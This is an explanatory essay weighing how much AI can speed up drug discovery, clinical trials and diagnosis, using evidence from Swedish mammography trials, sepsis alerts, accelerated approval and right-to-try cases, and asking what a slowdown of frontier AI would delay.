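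**Biological data.** AI works best where scientists have already collected good data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from the Protein Data Bank, a large, clean collection of shapes that laboratories had worked out over about 50 years. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that nothing like it exists for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases. Researchers who want to know why a tumour stopped responding to a drug can take a sample, but measuring a cell's contents kills it, so they can't watch the same cells evolve. Many older results are in paper notebooks or in files that are hard to combine. Some companies now run laboratory experiments in bulk to produce data for AI. This will help, but the cells and animals in those experiments grow no faster than before.

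**Recruiting patients.** AI can match patients to trials and choose hospitals that are likely to find volunteers. If it also finds drugs with large effects, companies could run smaller trials and fill them sooner. As a rule of thumb, doubling the size of an effect cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter. If results varied as much as in rentosertib's trial, a new trial would need about 36 patients per group, twice as many as that trial had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 119 millilitres in lung capacity. It would need about 144 per group to have the same chance of detecting a difference half that size.

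Even a drug that works well can take years to test. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials easier to run, argues that people confuse the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. Teslo gives the example of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, so researchers can tell early on which drugs are promising, and 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8% across diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development. Fractures are infrequent, so a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

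The wait can be much shorter in a disease that kills quickly. About 15% of IPF patients die each year, going by the three-year survival rate. If a drug prevented all those deaths, then after a year of a trial with 100 patients on the drug and 100 on placebo, there would be about 15 deaths in the placebo group and none in the drug group, a gap too large to put down to chance. Slow trials are therefore less of an obstacle to a cure for a terminal illness than to a drug that prevents fractures or dementia. So far, AI has not produced a drug with an effect anywhere near that large.

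**Paperwork and manufacture.** Anthropic's founders say their AI can cut the writing of trial reports "from months to minutes". This is useful, but companies write these reports after patients have finished the trial, so it saves only a few months out of seven to ten years. A company also has to show that its factory makes the same product every time. Regulators normally want about a year of data on how the drug keeps in storage, and better software can't shorten those tests. Companies can collect these data during the trials, so manufacture would become a serious bottleneck mainly if trials got much shorter.

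### Decades of progress in a few years?

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), an essay by the head of Anthropic, makes the most detailed case for expecting a much greater speed-up. Amodei imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It would plan experiments and direct robots or human assistants, as well as analyse data. He guesses that biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

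Amodei thinks that more than half of all progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. If talent is the limit, a vast supply of it might make such discoveries ten times as frequent. Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold increase, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on others.

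Amodei also argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so companies need huge studies to detect the benefit and weigh it against side effects. The Covid vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months. Amodei thinks a year from start to finish would be realistic for drugs that good.

At today's average timings, making laboratory work ten times faster would save a little over two years per drug, while cutting human trials from seven years to one would save six. If both happened, almost three quarters of the time saved would come from trials, where AI has saved the least time so far. Faster discovery alone would still give companies more drugs to test, and probably better ones, but patients would wait years for each of them.

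In November 2026, Amodei went further, telling investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would all be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". The founders' letter to investors referred more cautiously to "potentially curing" such diseases. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, rejected the claims about cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness, and a biotech executive joined the doctors who objected, as Constantin reports.

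The length of drug trials supports the critics. Cancer drugs take an average of 10.8 years to get through the three phases of trials, and fewer than 5% succeed. At that pace, a drug first given to a patient today would not be on sale within the decade. For Amodei to be right, trials would have to become several times faster almost at once, or the cures would have to be among the drugs already in testing. Even then, doctors could hardly call a common cancer a relic until they had treated most patients and watched them for years. Amodei also has a financial interest in the forecast, but admitted earlier in 2026 that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

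Javorsky (2026), in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, makes the fullest case against the forecast. Javorsky, who lost a parent to oesophageal cancer, found that five-year survival for that disease had risen only from 20% to 21.9% in 14 years. Javorsky thinks a shortage of intelligence was never the main obstacle. By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and only 73 days by 2020, and there are more good scientists than laboratories can support, yet this has brought few extra cures. AI is good at games like chess because they have complete rules and give instant feedback. Biology lacks both, and more computing can't speed up biological processes such as pregnancy.

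Incentives are the other part of Javorsky's argument. Investors expected to put about $540 billion into building superintelligence in 2026, while the US National Cancer Institute had a budget of $7.2 billion the year before. In *AI vs Cancer*, a summary of the essay, Javorsky describes American health care as a system in which everyone sees things getting worse but nobody can change course alone. Teslo's work gives a clearer example of how incentives hold back cures. For blood cancers, regulators usually accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement used in place of evidence that patients live longer. Those cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours, for which regulators accept such measurements only about half the time.

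Some of Javorsky's evidence is weaker than it looks. Javorsky argues that growing knowledge has hardly affected cancer deaths or drug approvals. But the US cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, according to the American Cancer Society, partly because people smoke less. The FDA also approved about twice as many new drugs a year in the early 2020s as in the 2000s. And having more papers is not the same as having more intelligence. If researchers publish faster than anyone can read, that might be a reason to want an AI that can read everything. Javorsky also compares budgets, but investors who gave up on superintelligence would not necessarily fund cancer research instead.

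Javorsky's view of what AI has done so far is better supported. The tools that have helped medicine are mostly specialised AI that small companies and universities built from carefully chosen data, and AI companies use the success of these tools to support their promise that a much more general system will cure cancer. The phase 2 results fit this view, since they show that AI does well at chemistry but no better than people at the biology of disease.

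Future trials could show who is right. Amodei's side would need AI-found drugs to succeed in phase 2 much more often than 40% of the time. If 60 of the next 100 succeeded, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. It would also need drugs for serious diseases to get from first human dose to approval in two or three years without the urgency of a pandemic. Javorsky's side would need the phase 2 rate to stay near 40% even for drugs chosen with far more capable models than those of 2023. It should also be able to show that better data or earlier endpoints bring more new treatments than the same money spent on AI. Nobody has the results to settle this yet, because the drugs in the published count come from AI that is several years old.

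### How much later would treatments arrive?

A slowdown in frontier AI would delay some of the medical benefits that AI might bring, by different amounts for different treatments. People who oppose a slowdown often argue as if medicine would lose all of them. The table compares a slowdown in which frontier AI reaches each new level of ability a year late with a complete stop to the use of AI in medicine.

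| Treatment | Frontier AI advances a year late | Medical AI stops altogether |
|---|---|---|
| Drug already in human trials | No delay | Little or no delay |
| Drug that specialised AI would find | Little or no delay | About 1 to 3.5 years |
| Drug that needs much more capable AI | Up to about a year | Decades, if Amodei is right |

Insilico appears to have saved 1 to 3.5 years on rentosertib, which may be more than a typical project would save. A complete stop would also deprive patients of new uses for old drugs, such as baricitinib for Covid, and of any improvement in phase 1 success. But few people who want to slow frontier AI are asking for a complete stop. A slowdown would leave existing models available, and researchers are still learning what they can do with them.

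The bottom row matters most for the argument about lives. If Amodei is right that AI will soon do ten years of biology in one, a cure that human scientists would otherwise find in 2076 would arrive around 2032 with powerful AI from 2027. If powerful AI came a year late, the cure would arrive around 2033. So even on his forecast, a one-year slowdown delays the cure by only about a year and it still arrives more than four decades earlier than it would without powerful AI, though many people could die in that extra year.

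If Javorsky and Teslo are right, the delay would be smaller. If laboratories produced 300 good candidates a year but hospitals had enough staff and volunteers to test only 200, the queue would reach 300 after three years. If discovery then stopped for a year, hospitals would still test 200 drugs from the queue, and the number of new treatments would not fall. Patients would lose only if the missing candidates were better than the ones in the queue. With such a backlog, adding trial sites would help patients sooner than a more capable AI would.

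A slowdown could also do damage indirectly, for example if frightened investors stopped funding medical AI along with other AI. Javorsky expects the opposite, because the race to build superintelligence is drawing money away from biotechnology. Both effects are hard to predict. Based on the evidence up to December 2026, a year's delay in frontier AI would have made almost no difference to the AI-found drugs now in late trials, since their designers did not use today's frontier models. A delay could, however, hold back treatments that nobody has found yet.

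## Should AI tools for diagnosis and care wait for trials?

Hospitals can already buy AI tools that read scans or warn of dangerous infections. These tools matter for fatal illness mainly because doctors can cure many cancers and infections if they catch them early. Patients can therefore die while hospitals wait for a good tool, but a bad tool can distract staff or make them think a sick patient is well.

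Newton argued against waiting for trials in a November 2026 article that relies on two studies. One is about breast screening and the other about sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. Newton heads xCures, which sells AI software for doctors, and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Newton quotes both studies accurately, but the breast screening study is much stronger evidence than the sepsis study.

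### The Swedish mammography trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden tested whether AI could take over part of that work. After each woman's X-ray, a computer randomly assigned her to AI-supported reading or to the usual double reading. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious spots on the riskier images. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest.

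The first four rows of the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last row is derived from rates in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
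|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The radiologists' own judgement still mattered a great deal, as they called back only 39% of the women whose scans the software put in its highest risk group.

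Finding more cancers does not prove that women are better off. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. Doctors call finding these tumours overdiagnosis, and it can lead to treatment that women do not need. The number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings, is a better measure of whether screening helps, because these cancers are often aggressive and screening is meant to catch them early.

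The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and they did. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* went further, reporting that AI had reduced interval cancers and improved patients' outcomes. A European expert panel correctly describes the reduction as nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

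In the table, radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared over the next two years. Part of that gap may be chance. But if most of the 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen much more. Many of the 76 would probably have gone undetected until the next screening or later, and a few perhaps forever. However, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive early cancers, which suggests that overdiagnosis was not the main explanation.

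The trial's published results do not show whether fewer women died. Kristina Lång, the radiologist who led it, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". That is reasonable, but the rate did not clearly fall. Even a trial this large is too small to measure AI's effect on deaths. Suppose one in ten of the 355 women with cancer in the double-reading group eventually died of it, and AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths. The difference would be about four deaths, which chance could easily hide. Programmes that insisted on proof that AI reduces deaths would have to wait many years for a much bigger trial.

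### Sepsis alerts

Newton's other example is an alert system that Johns Hopkins University researchers installed in five hospitals. It monitored the vital signs and laboratory results of 590,736 patients and warned staff of signs of sepsis. Among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, deaths were 18.7% lower.

That percentage comes from the study's main comparison, which covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before anyone had started antibiotics. The researchers compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert got a slower response or none. This comparison did not include hospitals without the alert, and nobody randomly assigned patients to a fast or slow response.

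Suppose, for example, that 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and 10% of them die, while another 1,000 have other illnesses that hide the signs of sepsis and 25% of them die. Clinicians quickly confirm 600 of the obvious cases and 400 of the hidden ones. Of these quickly confirmed patients, 160 die, compared with 190 of the remaining 1,000. The quickly confirmed group has 16% fewer deaths, even though the alert and the quick response had no effect in this example.

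The Johns Hopkins researchers adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, which removes some of this problem, but they could not adjust for things missing from hospital records, such as how busy the nurses were. The result is a good reason to think that a fast response helps, but it doesn't show how many of these patients would have died without the software. Of Newton's two studies, only the mammography study was a randomised trial.

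Other studies of sepsis alerts are encouraging but leave the same doubt. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used alerts. But hospitals often introduce an alert as part of a wider effort to treat sepsis faster, which could itself save lives. A randomised trial in Thailand measured a more modest outcome, how quickly patients got antibiotics. With an AI alert, 68% of sepsis patients got them within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% without it, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*.

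A sepsis model installed in hundreds of US hospitals did badly when outsiders tested it. Epic Systems, which supplies record software to hospitals, released the model in 2018. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers checked it against the records of 27,697 patients. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that it had missed two-thirds of those with sepsis and often raised false alarms. When comparing a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, the model scored the first higher only 63% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Epic disputed the findings. One of the researchers replied, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which are too imprecise to be useful to patients.

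The model also used antibiotic orders to make its predictions, although a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's accuracy was 87% overall but only 53% before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model therefore often flagged infections that doctors already suspected.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version ranked pairs of patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system, compared with 65% to 84% for the old one. False alarms are still a serious problem. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients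 it flagged did not have sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one. The study did not measure whether either version saves lives.

### When waiting costs lives and when haste does

A tool that works in one hospital may fail in another. The University of Michigan would have to set the alarm on Epic's new sepsis model to go off at a score of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia would have to set it at 37. If Michigan used Emory's setting, it would miss many more patients with sepsis. Even among AI tools authorised by the FDA, almost half in one analysis had no clinical validation, according to *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024).

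Checking a tool locally does not have to take long. Emory's part of the test lasted two months and included 1,880 patients with sepsis. Unlike a drug, an alert can also be tested without putting patients at risk from its errors, because a hospital can record its warnings without showing them to staff.

Even a two-month delay can lead to avoidable deaths. Of those 1,880 patients, 181 died in hospital. If a good alert would have prevented 5% of such deaths, keeping it silent for two months would result in about nine more deaths. But suppose a bad alert raised deaths by just 1%, because it drew nurses away from other patients, and the hospital kept it for three years. At the same death rate, about 33 more patients would die. Both percentages are guesses, but a short test looks worthwhile if there is a real chance that the alert is bad.

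Staff also have to be able to act on a tool's results. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians at Johns Hopkins evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. At one large health system that used Epic's model, staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023. The Johns Hopkins designers had worked with nurses and intensive-care doctors from the start, which probably helped, although the two systems also differed in other ways. Newton accepts part of this criticism and thinks some hospitals were right to cut back AI tools that gave "noise instead of insight". A ward with too few nurses to answer the alerts loses little by waiting. Mammography software is easier to adopt because it reduces staff's work.

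Harm from a bad tool can be as hard to notice as harm from a useless drug. A hospital that records only the cases its tool catches will think the tool is working well. A missed breast cancer may turn up two years later in a different clinic. The Swedish researchers could count such cases because they could use a regional cancer registry. Hospitals had used Epic's first model for about three years before the Michigan test showed how much it missed.

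The harm of waiting also depends on what care patients get without the tool. Lång's team planned a trial in Ethiopia, where AI would help assess breast ultrasound scans in places that have no radiologists. Software that was less accurate than a Swedish specialist could still save lives there. In Harvard GSAS's *Will Medical AI Do More Harm*, a researcher weighs the harm a poorly tested tool could do to many people against the needs of patients who cannot see a doctor at all.

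### Wait, run a trial, or adopt and monitor

A hospital that is offered a new tool has three main choices.

| Choice | Who gets the tool meanwhile | What the hospital learns | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Nobody | Only what others find out | Patients miss a real benefit |
| Run a trial while using it | Some patients, chosen at random | Whether the tool itself made the difference | The trial is too small or too slow to settle the matter |
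| Adopt it and monitor | Everybody | Whether results changed, but often not why | A bad tool affects everyone before staff notice |

A trial can give patients a tool years before the final results. Half the women in the Swedish trial had AI-supported screening, and the first of them had it in 2021, nearly five years before the interval cancer results came out. Radiologists would probably have found about 76 more cancers in the other group if they had used AI there too, but nobody knew that in advance.

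England took this approach in November 2026, when it started a trial that The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes as the largest of its kind. About 660,000 women at some 30 centres will take part unless they opt out. Researchers will randomise whole clinic days, so women who come on the same day have their scans read the same way. The trial will include about six times as many women as the Swedish one, so it has a much better chance of showing whether interval cancers fall. The researchers will also work out how to monitor the software if the whole country adopts it, according to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*.

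*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports results from Denmark and Germany, which have gone further with everyday use. In Denmark, radiologists found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, up from 7.0 without it, and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither country assigned women at random. Other things may have changed in Denmark between the periods without and with AI, and German radiologists chose when to use the software. Still, both results agree with the Swedish trial, which makes them more convincing.

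A mammography programme that is short of radiologists has good reason to adopt a tested system now, while continuing to count missed cancers and false alarms. Lång also wants continuous monitoring because the effects may differ between programmes and change over time, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half*. The Swedish result does not automatically apply to other products. The British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* notes that the benefit depends on the tool and on how a programme uses it.

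For a new sepsis alert, the evidence supports more caution, starting with a silent test and then a trial. Newton argues against a general slowdown of AI, not against this kind of testing, and the article's best evidence comes from a Swedish trial. The trial need not delay the rollout much. Few hospitals can train every ward at once, so some wards will get the alert before others anyway. If the hospital chooses the order at random, it can compare deaths in wards that have the alert with deaths in those still waiting.

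## Do dying patients gain from treatments that are not fully tested?

A hospital can test an alert silently, without any risk to patients, but testing a drug requires somebody to take it. Many people think a dying patient should be free to take a drug long before its trials finish, because someone who will die anyway has nothing to lose.

An experimental drug can kill a patient who had months or years left. In early cancer trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute between 2000 and 2019, about 0.7% of patients died from the treatment. In the most recent of those trials, tumours shrank substantially in about 18% of patients, but a smaller tumour does not always mean a longer life. Trial doctors also choose fairly fit patients and watch them closely, so sicker people who take the same drugs outside a trial would probably do worse.

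Side effects from a drug that is not fully tested can ruin the time a patient has left, and a family can spend its savings on a drug that insurers will not cover. The patient may also miss a better treatment, since many trials turn away people who have recently taken another experimental drug. And if anyone can get a drug outside a trial, few people will join one and risk being given a placebo, so doctors may never learn whether the drug works, which hurts future patients most.

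A person with three months to live risks far less than a healthy person with decades ahead. So it can be reasonable for dying patients to accept worse odds than others would. How much they gain depends on how often the drugs work.

### From AIDS to right to try

In 1986 the drug company Burroughs Wellcome tested AZT, the first drug to work against HIV, on 282 people who were already ill. Within months, 19 of the 137 people on placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. The company stopped the trial and gave the drug to more than 4,000 other patients before the FDA approved it in March 1987.

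Activists still thought the system was far too slow. In October 1988, more than a thousand protesters from the group ACT UP besieged the FDA's headquarters near Washington, and police arrested over 170 of them. Later that month the agency published rules, already in preparation, that let it approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after phase 2. From 1989, people who could not join a trial of ddI, another HIV drug, could take it while the trials went on, and more than 20,000 did before its approval in 1991. In 1992 the FDA added accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, if it runs further trials to confirm the benefit.

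Accelerated approval soon helped save many lives. In late 1995 and early 1996, the FDA used it to approve the first protease inhibitors, which suppress HIV when patients take them with older drugs. The US death rate from AIDS fell by 47% between 1996 and 1997.

By 1994, some activists had become more cautious. A large European trial had found that people who took AZT before they had symptoms lived no longer than people who waited. That year the Treatment Action Group, which had split off from ACT UP, urged the FDA not to rush approval of the first protease inhibitor, because patients already had several HIV drugs and very little information about how best to use them.

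Cancer patients have gone to court to seek access to experimental drugs. Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old student with head and neck cancer, tried and failed to get cetuximab, an experimental drug that her doctor thought might help. She died in 2001, and the FDA approved the drug for that type of cancer in 2006. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which asked the FDA to let companies sell drugs to terminally ill patients once the drugs had completed phase 1 trials.

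The opinions in the D.C. Circuit's *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007) set out both sides. The Alliance accepted that patients with other treatments should wait for full evidence. It argued that patients with no other treatment could die waiting and should be free to choose a drug that had met a lower standard. The FDA answered that doctors need a reasonably precise estimate of how many patients respond, and enough experience with the drug to spot serious harm. It said most experimental cancer drugs could kill patients and could greatly affect the quality of their remaining life.

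Average success rates support the FDA's worry. Only about one in five drugs that pass phase 1 reaches the market, according to Sertkaya and Berger's figures. Under the Alliance's plan, patients would have paid mostly for drugs that later failed.

The judges had to decide only whether the US Constitution gives terminally ill patients a right to such drugs. In 2006 a three-judge panel held that it does. The full court reversed that decision by eight votes to two, because it found no such right "deeply rooted" in American history. It also doubted that a constitutional right could depend on a drug passing phase 1, a stage defined by regulations that the FDA can change. The Alliance had compared taking a drug to self-defence. California Healthline's *Court Denies Terminally Ill Patients Access to Experimental Drugs* reports Judge Thomas Griffith's reply that self-defence does not entitle people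 to take any risk regardless of scientific judgement.

Judge Judith Rogers dissented. She thought the case concerned a right to try to save one's own life, and that the majority had misdescribed it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Rogers’ Abigail Alliance Dissent* quotes her accusing the court of "a stunning misunderstanding of the stakes". The majority suggested that patients take their case to Congress.

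Campaigners also pushed for state laws. The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank, helped pass right-to-try laws in 41 states, and President Trump signed a federal Right to Try Act in May 2018.

### Two ways to get an unapproved drug

American patients who cannot join a trial now have two routes to an unapproved drug. The older one, expanded access, needs the FDA's permission, while the newer one, right to try, does not.

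| | Expanded access | Right to try |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Has a serious or life-threatening disease and no comparable alternative | Has a life-threatening disease and has exhausted approved treatments |
| Drug | Any unapproved drug whose possible benefit justifies the risk, in the FDA's judgement | A drug that has passed phase 1 and is still in development |
| FDA permission | Required | Not required |
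| Ethics review | Required | Not required |
| Company's agreement | Required | Required |

The FDA rarely refuses requests to give dying patients experimental drugs, although supporters of right to try assumed that it was keeping these drugs from patients. *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026), by the website FactCheck.org, reports that the agency allowed 17,806 of 17,964 single-patient requests (99%) in fiscal years 2019 to 2023. In an earlier period, it usually decided emergency requests immediately by telephone and took a median of four days to decide the others.

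More than a third of those requests came in 2020 and went to the FDA centre that handles vaccines and blood products, presumably because of Covid-19. But the agency also allowed 99% of requests in 2023 (2,261 of 2,288), according to FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*. The same centre, which also handles gene and cell therapies, allowed only 90% of its non-emergency requests that year (173 of 192). The FDA can therefore be more of an obstacle for these newer treatments than for treatments overall.

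Right to try has had little use by comparison. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs from 2018 to 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. Nobody has published the number of patients. Trump says the law has saved thousands of lives, but the White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence for the claim, and researchers who study the subject called it a gross exaggeration. In a survey of 238 cancer doctors, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% right to try.

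Drug companies turn down many more patients than the FDA does, according to Peter Lurie, a former FDA official. There is no official count of their refusals. The FDA's 99% approval rate leaves these patients out because a doctor needs the company's agreement before applying to the FDA. Companies may have only a small supply of the drug, or may fear losing trial volunteers. Under expanded access they can charge only enough to recover their costs, and the Abigail Alliance complained that this kept many of them from taking part. Clinical Leader (2025) warned companies to expect more frequent and sometimes aggressive requests.

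A law that removes the FDA from the process therefore removes the smaller obstacle, along with a check that some companies want. Johnson & Johnson insists on FDA oversight because the agency may have learned of dangers from confidential data that nobody else has seen. Jeffrey Singer, a doctor at the libertarian Cato Institute who supported the 2018 law, now says it failed. He still thinks the publicity taught patients about expanded access and pushed the FDA to simplify its form. Doctors can now complete the form within 45 minutes.

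Neither route would be easy for the retired teacher who wants rentosertib. She would qualify for right to try only after exhausting the approved drugs for her lung disease. For expanded access, her doctor would have to persuade the FDA that those drugs were not a satisfactory alternative. In both cases Insilico would have to agree, and it needs patients for its own American trial. Joining that trial would probably be her best chance.

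### How many early approvals paid off

Accelerated approval reaches far more patients than either of these routes, and researchers have followed up the results, mostly for cancer drugs. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), from the American Association for Cancer Research, summarises a study published that year in the medical journal *JAMA*. The study covered 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, so companies had had at least five years to confirm a benefit. They had confirmed one for 43% of these uses. According to the ASCO Post, a benefit meant longer survival or better quality of life.

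The FDA had nevertheless converted 63% of the 46 uses to regular approval, so at least nine got it without proof that patients lived longer or better. Companies had withdrawn another 22%, and trials of the remaining 15% were still running after a median of 6.3 years.

A larger study, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, found longer survival in 34 of 102 confirmatory trials. Quality of life improved in 14 trials, but only 35 reported on it, so for most of these drugs doctors cannot tell patients whether they will feel better.

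In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that early access gave patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, a total of 76,164 extra years of life. Between 2012 and 2020, about 178,700 of these patients had access to cancer drugs, for 90 uses, before their benefits had been confirmed. The researchers based their estimate on survival results from trials and the number of patients treated.

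That works out at about five months per patient, which many people with advanced cancer would be glad to have. But the gains were uneven. Three uses, one in melanoma and two in lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain, and more than half of the patients took drugs for uses that trials had not shown to lengthen life. Forty-one uses added no life, and four shortened it. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. American health economists usually regard $100,000 to $150,000 per year as good value.

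The estimate may be somewhat too low. Naci and colleagues did not know whether patients lived longer in 33 of the 90 uses, and they assumed no gain when there were no survival data, though some of those drugs may work. But the estimate also ignores side effects, and the results had been getting worse. In 2020, about a quarter of the patients with early access took a drug for a use that companies later withdrew.

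Delays in confirming the results made this worse. Breast cancer drugs that lengthened life spent an average of 16 months on provisional approval, while the others spent 36. As a result, more patients took the drugs that did not help. Faster confirmatory trials would have spared many patients from taking them, without making anyone wait longer for a good drug.

### A leukaemia pill and an ALS powder

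Naci and colleagues cite imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia, as a case where early access greatly helped patients. In this cancer, two chromosomes swap pieces and create an abnormal protein that makes white blood cells multiply. Imatinib blocks the protein. Before imatinib, about half of patients who could not have a bone marrow transplant died within roughly five years.

Doctors gave imatinib to the first patient in June 1998. In the first trial, 54 patients took an effective dose after older treatment had failed, and blood counts returned to normal in 53 of them. News spread among patients on the internet, and Novartis had made far too little of the drug. In 1999 more than 3,000 people signed a petition asking the company to speed up production. It did, and thousands of patients got imatinib before it went on sale.

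The FDA gave imatinib accelerated approval in May 2001, less than three years after the first dose, based on blood counts and tests for the abnormal chromosome. In a later trial of newly diagnosed patients, about 83% of those who started on imatinib were alive after ten years. Early evidence was enough because doctors knew what caused the disease and patients' blood counts do not return to normal on their own. The drug succeeded in 53 of 54 patients, so researchers did not need a placebo group to show that it had an effect.

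Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) is much harder to study. It destroys the nerves that control muscles, and most patients die within two to five years of their first symptoms. But some decline much faster than others, so in a small trial, chance differences between the groups can easily look like a benefit of the treatment.

The company Amylyx tested the drug Relyvrio in 137 people with ALS. Over six months, patients on the drug declined about 25% more slowly than those on placebo, according to *Current State and Future Directions in the Therapy of ALS*. Paganoni, Quintana and colleagues (2023) report in *Analysis of sodium phenylbutyrate and taurursodiol survival effect in ALS* that these patients also lived a median of 4.8 months longer. One of the study's authors worked for Amylyx.

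In March 2022, the FDA's outside advisers voted six to four that the evidence for Relyvrio, Amylyx's ALS drug, was too weak. Patients and the ALS Association pressed for approval anyway. At a second meeting in September, Amylyx promised to withdraw the drug if a larger trial failed, and the advisers voted seven to two in favour. The FDA approved it later that month. *Current potential therapeutics of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* notes that this was full approval, although there were no phase 3 results. Amylyx charged about $158,000 a year for the drug.

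The larger trial of Relyvrio had 664 patients and lasted 48 weeks. *Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* reports that patients on the drug declined about as fast as those on placebo, and that it did not improve survival, breathing or quality of life. On 4 April 2024, Amylyx (2024) announced that it was withdrawing the drug, though patients already taking it could continue free of charge. Storey (2024), in *ALS Patients Lose Another Treatment Option*, observes that the company had kept its promise.

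People still disagree about whether the approval was a mistake. A critic quoted in Pharmaceutical Executive (2024) says patients "were duped" and that they and their insurers wasted hundreds of millions of dollars. The ALS Association stands by its campaign because the early trial was promising. A decision can be reasonable and still turn out badly. Relyvrio's side effects, mainly stomach trouble, were fairly mild. Patients were also lucky that the big trial was well under way before the approval, so they had an answer in 18 months. If Amylyx had started it later, people might have kept paying for a useless drug for years.

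### The breast cancer transplants

Early adoption can do far more harm when a treatment is dangerous as well as useless. In the 1980s, doctors began to treat advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy. These doses also destroy the bone marrow, which makes blood, so doctors removed some marrow or blood stem cells first and put them back afterwards. Tumours often shrank dramatically, but the early studies had no control group, and the women in them were younger and fitter than most patients.

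The FDA had no authority over the treatment, because it combined a medical procedure with drugs that were already on sale. Insurers were the only real check on its use, and many refused to pay for something they called experimental. Patients sued, and in 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million to the family of Nelene Fox, who had died after her insurer refused to cover a transplant. Several states passed laws that forced insurers to pay. More than 20,000 American women had the treatment, and some estimates put the number at about 40,000.

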